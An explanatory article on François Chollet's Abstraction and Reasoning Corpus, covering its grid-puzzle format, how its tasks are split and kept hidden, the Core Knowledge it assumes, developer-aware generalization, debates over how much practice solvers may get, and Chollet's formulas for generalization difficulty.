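# Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus: hidden test tasks, limited attempts and limits on practice

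## What an ARC task asks and how the corpus is divided

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of 1,000 puzzles on coloured grids. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published it in November 2019 as an intelligence test for people and machines. Each puzzle, or task, shows a few grids before and after some change. The test-taker must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require no language and no facts about the world. Chollet reported that people could solve most of them without practice, and that to his knowledge no existing machine-learning technique could make any progress on them.

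*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which introduced ARC, objects to judging AI by its skill at board games and video games. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, so their skill is a sign of a more general ability to learn. A chess program's skill need not show this ability, because its makers can build in what they already know about the game (its priors, in Chollet's vocabulary) or train it on as many games as they like (its experience), and can in effect reach whatever level of play they want. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into skill at tasks new to it. ARC is his attempt to test this, which requires unfamiliar tasks and some control over what the test-taker brings to them.

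In 2024, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, which runs competitions on the benchmark. The 2019 corpus is now called ARC-AGI-1, and it has two successors. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of tasks in the same format, on 24 March 2025, and ARC-AGI-3, in which the test-taker explores small games without instructions, on 25 March 2026. AI systems have since scored highly on both. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four competition teams passed 85% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 that year, and the best scored 91.25%. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one kind of software around the model and 70.3% with another.

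### From demonstrations to an answer

A grid is a rectangle of cells, from 1x1 to 30x30, and each cell holds one of ten symbols. People see the symbols as colours, while the data files store them as the digits 0 to 9. In the 2019 corpus the median grid is nine cells high and ten wide. A task begins with demonstration pairs, each made up of an input grid and its correct output grid. Chollet counted an average of 3.3 pairs per task. The task then gives a test input without its output, though a few tasks have two or three test inputs. The same unstated rule turns every input in the task into its output.

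Here is an invented task, much easier than most real ones:

```
Demonstration 1          Demonstration 2          Test

1 0 0      0 0 1         3 0 0      0 0 3         6 0 0      ? ? ?
1 2 0  ->  0 2 1         0 0 4  ->  4 0 0         6 6 0  ->  ? ? ?
1 0 0      0 0 1         0 5 5      5 5 0         0 0 7      ? ? ?
```

In the first demonstration a column of 1s goes from the left edge to the right. Several rules would do that. Perhaps the 1s move to the right and everything else stays put. Perhaps the whole grid turns through 180 degrees, or flips left to right as in a mirror; this input looks the same upside down, so the half turn and the mirror give the same result. The second demonstration decides between them. A half turn would carry the 3 from the top left corner to the bottom right, and it ends up at the top right. The 4 travels leftwards, so "move to the right" is wrong too. The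 mirror accounts for every cell in both pairs, and on the test input it gives this:

```
0 0 6
0 6 6
7 0 0
```

The test-taker has to build the output grid from nothing and must first decide how big to make it. This is trivial in the mirror task, where every output is the same size as its input, but in many other tasks it is part of the puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) shows a task in which the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured shapes and put each into the hole with the same outline.

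ARC resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, the classic non-verbal intelligence test, but is much harder to solve by blind guessing. As Mitchell (2021) describes Raven's test in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, the test-taker sees a three-by-three arrangement of figures with one missing and picks the missing figure from eight candidates, so a blind guess succeeds one time in eight. Someone guessing blindly at the mirror task would face 10⁹ possible grids even if they knew that the answer was 3x3. For a 10x10 answer, the number is 10¹⁰⁰. Blind guessing therefore plays no part in ARC scores, though luck can still matter when a solver chooses between two plausible rules.

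An answer counts only if every cell matches the expected grid, and a task counts as solved only if the answer to each of its test inputs is right. The score is the fraction of tasks solved. An answer with one wrong cell in a 20x20 grid therefore scores the same as no answer. But partial credit would reward solvers who had misunderstood the rule. A solver who took the mirror task for a half turn would get five of the nine cells right, and copying the input unaltered would earn nearly full marks in a task where the rule changes only a few cells. Chollet nonetheless counted the all-or-nothing score among the weaknesses of the corpus because it lacks granularity.

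### Two things called training

Discussions of ARC use the word "training" for two different things, and the names in the official files make them easy to confuse. According to the notes that accompany ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, each task is a file with a "train" part, which holds the demonstration pairs, and a "test" part. The files are in two folders, "training" and "evaluation", where "training" refers to whole tasks. Every evaluation task therefore has its own "train" part, which the test-taker sees for the first time during the test.

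Test-takers are supposed to learn from the demonstration pairs. The training set consists of public tasks, with answers, that developers may study and train models on beforehand. Chollet intended it for developers to check their systems during development, for people to take as a mock exam, and for algorithms to learn the basic notions that the tasks rely on. In his view, a test-taker does not strictly need it, because each task has its own rule. The design excludes advance knowledge of the evaluation tasks, so whether a model that "trained on ARC" had such knowledge depends on which tasks it trained on.

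In 2019, Chollet divided the corpus into 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks, of which 400 were public and 200 private. No task appears twice, either within a set or across sets. Anyone can download the public evaluation tasks with their answers, so their value as a test depends on developers' restraint. ARC Prize asks developers not to look at these tasks during development or repeatedly modify an algorithm based on its score on them. With the private tasks, competition organisers can enforce these limits. Mitchell (2024), in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, notes that the training tasks are easier than the evaluation tasks.

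Some sources give different figures from the 2019 paper. ARC Prize's web page on the original corpus, *ARC-AGI-1*, gives its size as 800 tasks but lists four sets that total 1,000, including two hidden sets of 100 where the 2019 paper has one of 200. The ARC-AGI-2 paper also puts the private set at 100. These sources probably describe later practice. Mitchell points out that the 2020 competition scored entries on 100 of the 200 private tasks. In mid-2024, the organisers introduced another set of 100 for testing commercial models.

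Deciding whether two tasks are distinct is partly a matter of judgment. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues had reviewers treat a pair of tasks as redundant if a single program would probably solve both. A second mirror task with other colours, for example, would be redundant. The 2019 corpus had no such published check, and Chollet acknowledged that many of its tasks might overlap in their concepts, which could make shortcuts possible.

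### What the test-taker is supposed to know already

Every test assumes some prior knowledge. To see the first demonstration as a column of 1s changing sides, one must already see three cells as a single thing and have some notion of sides. Chollet wrote ARC's assumptions down and limited them to what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic notions that people have from early childhood. *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) draws on studies of infants, other primates and people in different cultures to argue that human knowledge rests on four systems, which represent objects, agents, numbers and geometrical forms. The four groups on Chollet's list closely match these systems.

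The group Chollet calls objectness covers the ability to see neighbouring cells, or cells of one colour, as an object, to recognise that object despite noise or when it is behind another, and to understand contact between objects. In one task, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. Goal-directedness means reading a pair of grids as the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line travelling to a target and turning at each obstacle. Chollet thought this useful to a solver but perhaps not strictly necessary, since the grids contain no time. Solvers use numbers and counting to find which shape appears most often or to sort objects by size, with quantities below about ten. Basic geometry and topology, which the mirror task draws on, include symmetry, rotation, scaling, connecting points with lines, and the difference between inside and outside.

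The list matters for fairness. A task that depended on knowing that an arrow points somewhere would favour people who grew up with arrows over a machine that had never been shown one, and a language model trained on internet text over a program its author wrote from scratch. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) later made the exclusions explicit for its games, which use no letters or digits, no recognisable pictures of things like keys or flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go".

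It is less certain that the list is correct. In *Precis of What Babies Know*, Spelke now counts at least six systems, adding places and social beings to the earlier four. Chollet conceded in 2019 that the nature of innate human knowledge was an open problem and that ARC might not capture it properly. An error in the list would do limited damage to a comparison between two machines, but more to a comparison between machines and people, because the test would then unintentionally favour one side.

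### Why people wrote the tasks

Chollet decided against using a program to generate ARC's tasks, although one could produce millions of them. Suppose a generator picks one of twenty transformations (mirror, half turn, change of colour and so on) and applies it to random grids to make a task. A developer who works out the twenty can write a solver that tries each of them on the demonstration pairs and keeps the one that fits. The solver will get every task right, including those not yet generated, but it will fail on a twenty-first transformation. The generator is probably simple, too, since the test's designer had to write it. Chollet made this criticism of tests like the C-Test, an earlier set of machine-generated reasoning problems by José Hernández-Orallo. A generator would also supply unlimited practice material, and so bring back the skill gained through practice that ARC was meant to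 exclude.

Chollet therefore did not formally define the space of possible tasks. A task can be anything that fits into pairs of grids and requires nothing beyond Core Knowledge. Chollet originally wrote only that most tasks were not generated by a program, whereas *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) states that humans created all of them.

Writing tasks by hand is slow and gives the designer no formal control over difficulty, and a handful of authors may have fewer ideas than they think. Chollet acknowledged these problems and sketched an alternative, a "teacher" program that would keep learning, draw on an outside source of complexity such as the real world, and generate new tasks suited to each solver. Other people can still build generators for handwritten tasks, and by 2024 Michael Hodel, a competitor, had released code that produces endless new instances of the 400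 training tasks.

Besides the tasks being made by hand, three rules must hold for a high score on ARC to be good evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense. First, neither the system nor its developers may know the evaluation tasks in advance. Second, the test-taker may submit only a few answers for each test input, three in the 2019 paper and two in the later competitions. Third, developers must not be able to raise a score at will by practising on an endless supply of similar tasks, though they may train on the public training set.

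## Tasks new to both the system and its developer

Chollet informally defines generalization as the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before, and distinguishes two kinds by who has not encountered them. System-centric generalization is a learning system's ability to handle situations that it has not encountered itself. Machine-learning researchers usually measure this kind, for example by fitting an image classifier to one set of pictures and counting its errors on others. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

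The mirror task from the previous section can be new to a system but not to its developer. Suppose an engineer gets hold of the task before the test, sees that the answer reverses each row, and writes a one-line program to do this. The test grid is the first data the program receives, and its answer is correct. This would be perfect generalization if only the program's history counted, but it is no generalization at all if the engineer's history counts too, because the engineer had already solved the task. Chollet gives the similar example of an engineer who solves an item from an IQ test and writes the solution as a program. He considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper on which someone writes a proof.

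Developer-aware generalization is the same as system-centric generalization if the developer counts as part of the system. Even a handwritten program that learns nothing can show it. For example, an engineer may study a hundred images, write fixed rules for classifying them, and then run the rules on new images. The errors on the new images measure developer-aware generalization. A handwritten ARC solver can likewise show it on tasks that its author has never seen.

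### Degrees of generalization

Chollet also grades generalization by how much new situations differ from earlier ones. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible continuation does not generalize, because nothing about the game is uncertain to the program or its maker. Local generalization, or robustness, means handling new examples of a known kind after seeing many others, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs labels another photograph. Broad generalization, or flexibility, covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a domestic robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet knew of nothing capable of this except humans and possibly other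 intelligent species, and thought that arguably no AI system had reached even the broad level.

ARC is designed to test broad generalization. Success on it would not establish extreme generalization, because its tasks are too similar in format and in the concepts they use. But each task has a new rule and only a few demonstrations of it, so a system that needs many examples of the same rule should fail.

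A benchmark's tasks can be too similar to the training tasks, and, separately, they can be new to the system but not to its developer. CoinRun, a video game for testing AI players, has both problems. A program generates levels that are new to the player, but they all belong to one game, and developers can run the program themselves. Chollet therefore classes CoinRun as a test of local generalization only. He would rather train a system on one game and test it on related games that play differently and that an independent arbiter keeps hidden from the developers.

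Evolution is, in a sense, the developer of humans. Chollet still credits people with developer-aware generalization because they now handle situations that no human met while the species was evolving.

### Evans's ANALOGY program

The requirement that tasks be new comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with mental testing. The designers of intelligence tests assumed that people would not have practised for them and would have to work out unfamiliar items on the spot. They had no reason to add a rule about developers, since nobody programs the person taking the test. Researchers began giving such tests to computers in the 1960s.

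*A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964) described a program called ANALOGY for questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these figures?" Most of the problems came from tests by the American Council on Education. Evans described each drawing by hand as a list of dots, lines and arcs with their coordinates, so the program did not process the drawings themselves.

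In one problem, figure A has a dot above a triangle, with a small rectangle inside the triangle. In figure B the dot is gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. ANALOGY first splits the figures into objects. It calculates relations such as "inside", "above" and "left of", and searches for rotations, reflections and changes of size that turn one object into another. Then it constructs a rule that turns A into B: remove the top object, and move the inner object to the left of the outer one. It drops details from this rule, such as the exact shapes, until the rule also turns figure C into one of the answers. If several of these less detailed rules work, ANALOGY uses a formula to pick the one that keeps the most of the original.

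Evans estimated that ANALOGY could solve between 15 and 20 questions on a 30-question test. The median score of college-preparatory students ranged from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth. Under the usual interpretation of such tests, the program was about as intelligent as a teenager.

In Chollet's view, the developers of such programs are the ones solving the problems. They can look at the test, work out the abstract form of its questions and write down a method for answering them. Much in Evans's paper supports this. Evans chose which relations the program should look for, which transformations it should try, and a scoring formula that agreed well with human opinion. He later extended the program to separate overlapping shapes. Developers played a similar role decades later in a program for Raven's matrices by Lovett and colleagues, which Mitchell describes. It solved 56 of 60 problems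 after people had divided the pictures into objects for it and its developers had given it a vocabulary of possible changes.

Still, Chollet's description fits ANALOGY less well than it fits the one-line mirror program. ANALOGY contained no answers to particular problems, and its rule-finding half used no geometry. When Evans replaced a circle in one answer figure with a square, the program chose the same figure but found a different rule to justify it. Some of its success may therefore have been real generalization, even if Evans is counted as part of the system. Evans reported no score on problems he had not looked at while writing the program, so we cannot tell how much.

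### The argument for the rule

The case for making the tasks unknown to both parties has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A score shows an ability to handle new tasks only if nobody supplied the answers, or a recipe for producing them, beforehand.
2. A developer can supply them in code, just as a dataset can supply them through training.
3. Therefore the evaluation tasks must be unknown to both the system and its developer.

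Machine learning developers usually keep test examples out of the training data, but this does not stop them from studying the test themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation demonstrated this gap with a program that scores 100% on every public game in ARC-AGI-3 by replaying moves that people had made.

Some benchmarks, such as the language benchmark GLUE, combine many tasks to try to measure something more general than one skill. In Chollet's view they still measure skills, because a system's developers know all the tasks in advance and can prepare for each.

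Requiring that tasks be new to the developer is stricter than the argument needs, because a developer could read an evaluation task and make no use of it. But outsiders have no reliable way to check this, which is one reason the Foundation, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, never lists scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. The requirement is also not sufficient, because a hidden task may resemble a public one so closely that a procedure for solving the public one also solves it.

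### Hard cases

A developer who has seen only the public tasks still follows the rule, as long as the score comes from other tasks. What the developer learns from the public tasks may or may not help on hidden ones. To test this for ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses, the software around a model, for three public games. It then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without a harness. The Foundation concluded that the benefit of a specially engineered harness does not extend from seen games to unseen ones. However, neither of these games is among the three named targets, so these two results show that the benefit carried over unevenly.

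Everyone who builds an ARC solver knows the format and the Core Knowledge list. Chollet suggested using this knowledge to write the basic notions into a small programming language, then searching for programs in it that fit the demonstrations. This is less objectionable than what Evans did with ANALOGY, because ARC's format reveals less about the test. Evans also built in the notions that his test relied on, but he could examine real test questions and see which relations and transformations they used. ARC has no closed list of rules, so a developer who knows that objects and symmetry matter still does not know how a hidden task uses them. The built-in notions do count as priors, which lower a system's intelligence under Chollet's formula.

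The Foundation applies a stricter standard to the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, which compares commercial models. It tries to discount any special preparation for this kind of game, including training on imitations of it and using harnesses that contain strategies for it. It wants each model to be like a person who arrives at the testing centre knowing nothing about ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation cites Chollet's 2019 definition in support of this standard, but the 2019 rules for ARC let developers prepare for the format.

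Under the stricter standard, people can disagree about what counts as preparation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official harness held back its model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used a harness that retains the model's reasoning from move to move and compacts long conversations. With this harness, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first. OpenAI investigated these settings because the scores were puzzlingly low, so the benchmark did influence the choice. But the settings contain nothing about any game and cannot reveal a hidden rule, so they are hard to count as a developer's solution. The leaderboard now shows results with both kinds of harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's best scores as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with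 one that uses OpenAI's own features.

A model pretrained on web text that includes discussions of ARC may have seen many tasks that its developers have never looked at. This is the reverse of the situation with ANALOGY. Tasks must be new to both the system and its developers, so the developers' ignorance is not enough. If the text included public evaluation tasks and their answers, the model's score on those tasks no longer shows how well it handles new ones. If the text only described the format, the hidden tasks are still new to the model, which is in the same position as a developer who has read Chollet's paper.

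It is often difficult for outsiders to tell what a model's training data contained. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt presented the grids as digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses to display them. The Foundation took this as strong evidence that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material, though it does not show that the data included the tasks in the test.

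If an AI writes a solver before the test, that AI is a developer, and the evaluation tasks must be unknown to it and to the people who built it. Otherwise a company could pass knowledge of the tasks to the tested system by having one model write the program that another model runs.

In 2026, it is more common for an AI to write the programs during the test. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes a competition entry in which several AI agents work independently on each ARC-AGI-2 task, writing and testing programs that transform the grids. Another component inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system ran without internet access and scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Like the engineer's one-line mirror program, each program was written after its author had seen the task, but here the author is part of the system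 under test and received the task only when the test began. Chollet's theory separates an intelligent system from the "skill programs" it produces and attributes intelligence to the system. On this view, Frieder's agents may write any number of task-specific programs, provided that neither they nor Frieder knew the tasks beforehand.

### Objections

People have long complained that critics of AI research move the goalposts. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as playing good checkers, critics denied that this was thinking. Deducting the developer's contribution could look like another way to withhold credit from any machine whose workings people understand. Chollet replies that the complaint confuses the process of intelligence, which takes place in the researchers, with its product, the finished program.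 The rule also sets a goal in advance, and a system whose workings are fully understood would still pass if it solved tasks its makers had never seen.

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, doubts that Chollet's model of intelligence corresponds to anything definite. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) reports his view that anyone proposing such a model must say what important real-world phenomenon it captures, and that hardly any model could match a concept as broad as intelligence. Gurevich, a logician, also doubts that intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently, though he finds it hard to deny that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet admitted in 2019 that nobody had established what ARC scores predict outside the test. The objection is therefore a reason not to call ARC a measure of intelligence. It is a weaker argument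 against the rule about unknown tasks, because even a test meant only to measure skill at unfamiliar grid puzzles would need unfamiliar puzzles.

Gurevich's own main criticism concerns Chollet's attempt to put a number on novelty. Chollet uses algorithmic complexity, written H, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. H(X | Y) is the length of the shortest program that produces X when it receives Y as input. He then defines the generalization difficulty of a task as a fraction:

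```
H(solution | training solution) / H(solution)
```

The "solution" is the shortest program that does well enough in the evaluation, and the "training solution" is the shortest one that does as well as possible on the training examples. The fraction measures how much of the solution is missing from the training solution, so it is zero if the training solution already works in the evaluation. Suppose the training examples are two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". The shortest rule that fits them is probably "true if above zero", but it fails on a third point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds, so part of the solution was missing from the training solution.

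For the developer-aware version, Chollet adds the system's initial state to what the program in the numerator may use:

```
H(solution | training solution, initial system) / H(solution)
```

For the engineer's mirror program this is close to zero, because the initial system already contains the solution.

Gurevich objects that the result depends on the programming language used to measure the lengths. Changing the language can add a constant to every length. Theorists usually ignore such constants, but they matter in a fraction. For example, a task with a numerator of 1 and a denominator of 100 has a difficulty of 0.01, which means almost no novelty. In a language where every length is a million greater, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost 1 and means almost complete novelty.

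In Gurevich's paper, which is written as a dialogue, the other speaker suggests fixing one language with as little built-in information as possible. Gurevich accepts this in principle but adds that no program can compute H, or even approximate it to within a fixed error. He advises treating the mathematics as motivation, since he thinks Chollet's approach does not really rest on it.

This is a good defence of the rule, which requires only that the tasks be unknown, but it provides no way to measure the hard cases. A public task, a list of basic notions or a web discussion can reveal more or less about a hidden task, and the fraction was supposed to express how much. Chollet listed the lack of such a number among ARC's weaknesses and planned to estimate generalization difficulty from the performance of many people on each task. That would show how hard a task is for people, but not how close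 it is to the tasks that a particular developer has studied.

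## Why practice on similar tasks is limited

Keeping the evaluation tasks secret does not stop a developer from practising on very similar ones. Suppose the hidden set contains the mirror task, and a developer who has never seen it writes a program that generates a million puzzles, including thousands where the answer happens to be a reflected copy of the input. If a system trains on these puzzles, the developer has not broken the rule about unknown tasks, because the system first encounters the hidden task during the test. But the system has already had more practice with mirror images than a person could get in a lifetime.

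Chollet wanted to limit practice on similar tasks, mainly by designing tasks that are hard to imitate in bulk, so that developers cannot produce as much training data as they like. He did not forbid training on the public training set. Some other researchers would restrict practice further, and it is easy to mistake their position for his.

### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet claims that developers can "buy" skill, meaning that they can raise a system's performance on a known task without making it better at unfamiliar ones. One way is to build in knowledge. A programmer can write a chatbot with a prepared answer for each expected question, but nobody would expect it to handle a question the programmer did not think of. The other way is to add training data. It is less obvious that this also counts as buying skill, because the system has at least learned something from the data.

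Chollet's example is a hashtable, a data structure that stores items and finds them again by a key. If this one receives a situation it has not stored, it returns the entry for the most similar situation it has. Such a table could play a video game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball. The developer would run the game until the table held nearly every combination of ball and paddle positions, each with the right move. The table would then play almost perfectly, since any new situation would be only a pixel or two away from a stored one. But if the game were turned upside down, so that the ball rose and the paddle waited at the top, the table would be useless, even though a person would adapt within seconds.

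The table does generalize a little, because it can handle situations close to the stored ones. The developer decides at the start how the table measures similarity, and this determines how close a new situation must be. More data fills the gaps between stored situations but doesn't help the table handle situations further away. Chollet concludes that a system's ability to generalize is separate from how much it knows or how much data it has seen, and that more knowledge or data can raise its score without changing that ability.

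In 2019 Chollet thought that deep-learning models were much like this table. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it. If any system can get a high score this way, the score alone cannot show that a system generalizes well, whether or not neural networks in general are like the table.

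A literal table would do badly on ARC because there are too many possible grids to store a dense sample of them, even for the mirror rule alone. But a system can practise on rules instead of grids. If it has learned thousands of transformations and the hidden task uses one of them, or a similar one, it only has to recognise which. This is a larger version of the solver with twenty transformations, and it would have the same weakness when a task used a rule far from any it had practised.

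Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), a collection of machine-generated versions of Raven's matrices, has 1.2 million training problems, each of which combines relations, objects and attributes from a fixed list. The best network its creators tested solved 63% of the test problems when training and test could use the same combinations. Mitchell recounts that accuracy was notably lower when the test used combinations or values left out of the training problems.

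Networks trained on a later collection, RAVEN, could score high with hardly any reasoning. According to *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (2022), networks trained on the answer choices alone, without the questions, got more than 90% right, while people who saw the whole problem averaged 84%. The generator had made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one, so a network could find the right answer by picking the figure that had most in common with the others. ARC has no answer choices and so avoids this shortcut, but the example shows how a generator can leave clues to the answer that its designers did not notice.

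However, training on more data does not always produce skill. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (Ingram and Merritt, 2025) discusses an experiment in which other researchers trained a separate network for each of 400 ARC tasks, with up to a million examples per task. On one task, the network still had a success rate of zero. How much skill a system gains from data depends on the system, so we can't assume that unlimited data will bring any system to any level of skill.

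### What people have and what a machine can learn

The next premise is that people can solve most ARC tasks without practice because they already have Core Knowledge. Chollet divides what people are born with into three kinds: reflexes, strategies for learning, and some knowledge of the world, such as that objects do not vanish. Reflexes do not matter here, and a test of intelligence should measure learning strategies, so it must not control for them. It needs to control only for knowledge of the world, because a machine without it would be at a disadvantage and one with much more of it would have an unfair advantage.

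An algorithm that starts without this knowledge can learn some of it from the ARC training tasks. It can also learn how the tasks vary. Grids may or may not be symmetrical, the number of objects may differ, and the objects may move or stay put. One colour may serve as background while another marks the cells that will change.

In *Solving ARC visual analogies with neural embeddings and vector arithmetic* (2023), Thoms, Veldkamp and colleagues built a system that trains on ARC grids in a separate step before it attempts new tasks. They took about 1,950 grids from 300 training tasks and expanded them to about 40,000 by changing colours, rotating and mirroring. A neural network learned to compress each grid into 128 numbers and to reconstruct the grid from them. For a new task, the system subtracts the numbers for each demonstration's input from those for its output. In one version, it then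 adds the average difference to the numbers for the test input and converts the result into a grid. According to Thoms and colleagues, the network captures the general dimensions of the tasks, while the subtraction handles the few examples in each new task. The system solved only 2% of the public evaluation tasks, so the training helped it little, but its design makes it easy to separate the contribution of earlier training from that of the demonstrations.

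Some of what an algorithm learns by practicing on similar tasks is about ARC rather than the world. Chollet mentions that regular shapes are more likely to appear than complex ones and that quantities stay below about ten. Black is often the background. First-time test takers don't know these patterns and, if they can solve most tasks anyway, have little need to know them. A trained system might use them to choose between two rules that both fit the demonstrations. Its score would then partly reflect its practice, even on tasks it had never seen.

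Thoms and colleagues write that only the evaluation tasks count towards the score because algorithms might learn from the training tasks, whereas people would probably not need to. This arrangement, they say, lets algorithms familiarise themselves with the "task dimensions". They credit Chollet with the idea. It is unclear from their wording whether this familiarity only makes up for something that machines lack or gives them an advantage that the test should discount. Chollet himself did not write about task dimensions, and he was more definite about what developers may do.

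### What Chollet permits and forbids

| Activity | Position in the 2019 paper |
|---|---|
| Studying the whole training set and training a system on it | Permitted |
| Using the training set to teach an algorithm Core Knowledge | Permitted, and one of the purposes of the set |
| Learning from an evaluation task's demonstration pairs during the test | Permitted, and the point of the test |
| Knowing the evaluation tasks before the test | Forbidden to both the system and its developer |
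| Generating similar tasks in bulk for practice | No explicit ban, but designers should choose tasks that make this difficult |

Chollet evidently did not regard using the training set as cheating, since his own sketch of an ARC solver does so. The solver would search for a program that fits the demonstrations, reusing pieces of programs that had worked on other ARC tasks. It could also learn from its solutions to the training tasks which kinds of program are likely to be right.

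The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Chollet writes in his guidelines for an ideal test that it should be "a game for which it is not possible to practice in advance". Taken literally, this would rule out the training set too. But he also writes there that a test should require only a "human-sized amount of practice time or training data", and he objects specifically to unlimited data. He most likely means that practicing on a few hundred tasks is acceptable, while training on a million raises the score through sheer volume of data. He does not say how many tasks would be too many.

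ARC limits practice by giving only a few demonstration pairs for each task and by using tasks that Chollet thought would be hard to generate artificially. The second limit seemed effective at first. *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*, a newsletter article, describes the 800 tasks available to entrants in the first competition as "not nearly enough for even a small neural network to train on".

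Training examples are no longer scarce, because Hodel's generators can supply unlimited examples of the 400 original training tasks. The generators vary the grids but keep the rules. A million examples of a mirror task could make a network very good at mirroring, but would not directly teach it a rule missing from the 400 tasks. Developers who want more variety must also invent new rules, or get a program to invent them.

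ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* says entrants can train on all 1,000 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2. It also describes, without discouraging this, solvers that train on synthetic tasks because there are too few real ones. The organisers can keep the private tasks secret, but they rely on the tasks being hard to imitate to limit the benefit of practising on large numbers of similar ones. If a generator comes close enough to the kinds of rule in the hidden set, solvers can practise for the hidden tasks without seeing them.

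### Catching up or getting ahead

Machines might need a training phase that people can do without. Training may let them catch up by giving them what people already have before the test, or it may put them ahead, because people get no comparable preparation.

Ingram and Merritt trained a small neural network on examples from Hodel's generators. They say the training was meant to give a blank network the Core Knowledge that ARC assumes, rather than to build skill through practice. On ARC-AGI-2 tasks, it raised the share of cells that the network got right from 71.6% to 89.5%, though the network completed only 0.34% of the grids correctly. Ingram and Merritt take the improvement as proof that the knowledge carried over, but the evidence is weaker than that. Many tasks change only a few cells, so a network can get many more cells right by learning what ARC grids usually look like and when to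 leave cells unchanged.

Mitchell defends the stricter view. People do not need extensive training for Raven's matrices, and Mitchell argues that with such training the test would no longer measure their general intelligence. People learn to make abstractions and analogies in the world at large, and the test is supposed to sample this general ability. The networks that do well on Raven-like problems after extensive training cannot transfer what they have learned to any other task. Mitchell therefore recommends tasks that need little or no training, and would have machines train only on the core concepts that a test requires, not on examples of the test itself. Mitchell quotes Chollet's guideline about practice in support, but the recommendation is stricter than Chollet's rules for ARC, which let developers train on ARC tasks.

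*Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023), a survey of programs for Raven's test, also considers it unfair that developers train their systems on items like those in the test when human test-takers are not allowed to see the items beforehand. But in an experiment the survey mentions, people without prior experience failed almost all of 18 PGM problems, while those with experience scored above 80%. If people need practice too, withholding it from machines does not make the comparison fairer. The survey concludes that PGM may measure what people have learned more than how well they reason. The case for limiting practice is therefore most plausible for tests that people can pass without preparation, as Chollet believed of ARC. However, *Naive Artificial Intelligence* (2020) notes that although people can solve Raven's matrices without extensive training, training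 improves their results.

A neural network can solve some simple abstract reasoning puzzles without practicing on others. Barak and Loewenstein (2024) showed this in *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, using puzzles that show five images of shapes. One property, such as the size or number of the shapes, increases steadily from image to image, while others stay constant or vary at random. The solver must choose the next image from four candidates. For each puzzle, they started with a new network that had random weights and had never seen another puzzle. They adjusted it in ten small steps using only the five images, then had it choose the candidate that best continued the sequence. The networks got 58% right on average, compared with 25% for guessing.

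Some of the network's skill came from its design. The formula that compares neighbouring images assumes that some quantity changes by equal steps, which was true of these puzzles. The network also had layers of a type designed for images, and without them its average fell to 48%. Developers could therefore comply fully with a ban on practice and still build much of the understanding into the program before the test begins, as Evans did with ANALOGY. A rule that restricts only practice or only built-in knowledge will encourage developers to rely on the other.

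### Formulas for priors, experience and intelligence

Chollet's formal definition of intelligence counts both. It uses three fractions, each of which compares something with the length of the solution to a task:

```
Generalization difficulty:  GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

Priors:                     P  = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

Experience:                 E  = Σₜ [H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)
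```

The symbols have these meanings:

- H(x) is again the length of the shortest program that outputs x, here in bits, and H(x | y) is the length if the program receives y as input.
- Sol and TrainSol are the solution and the training solution from the earlier formula. For an ARC task, the training examples are the demonstration pairs.
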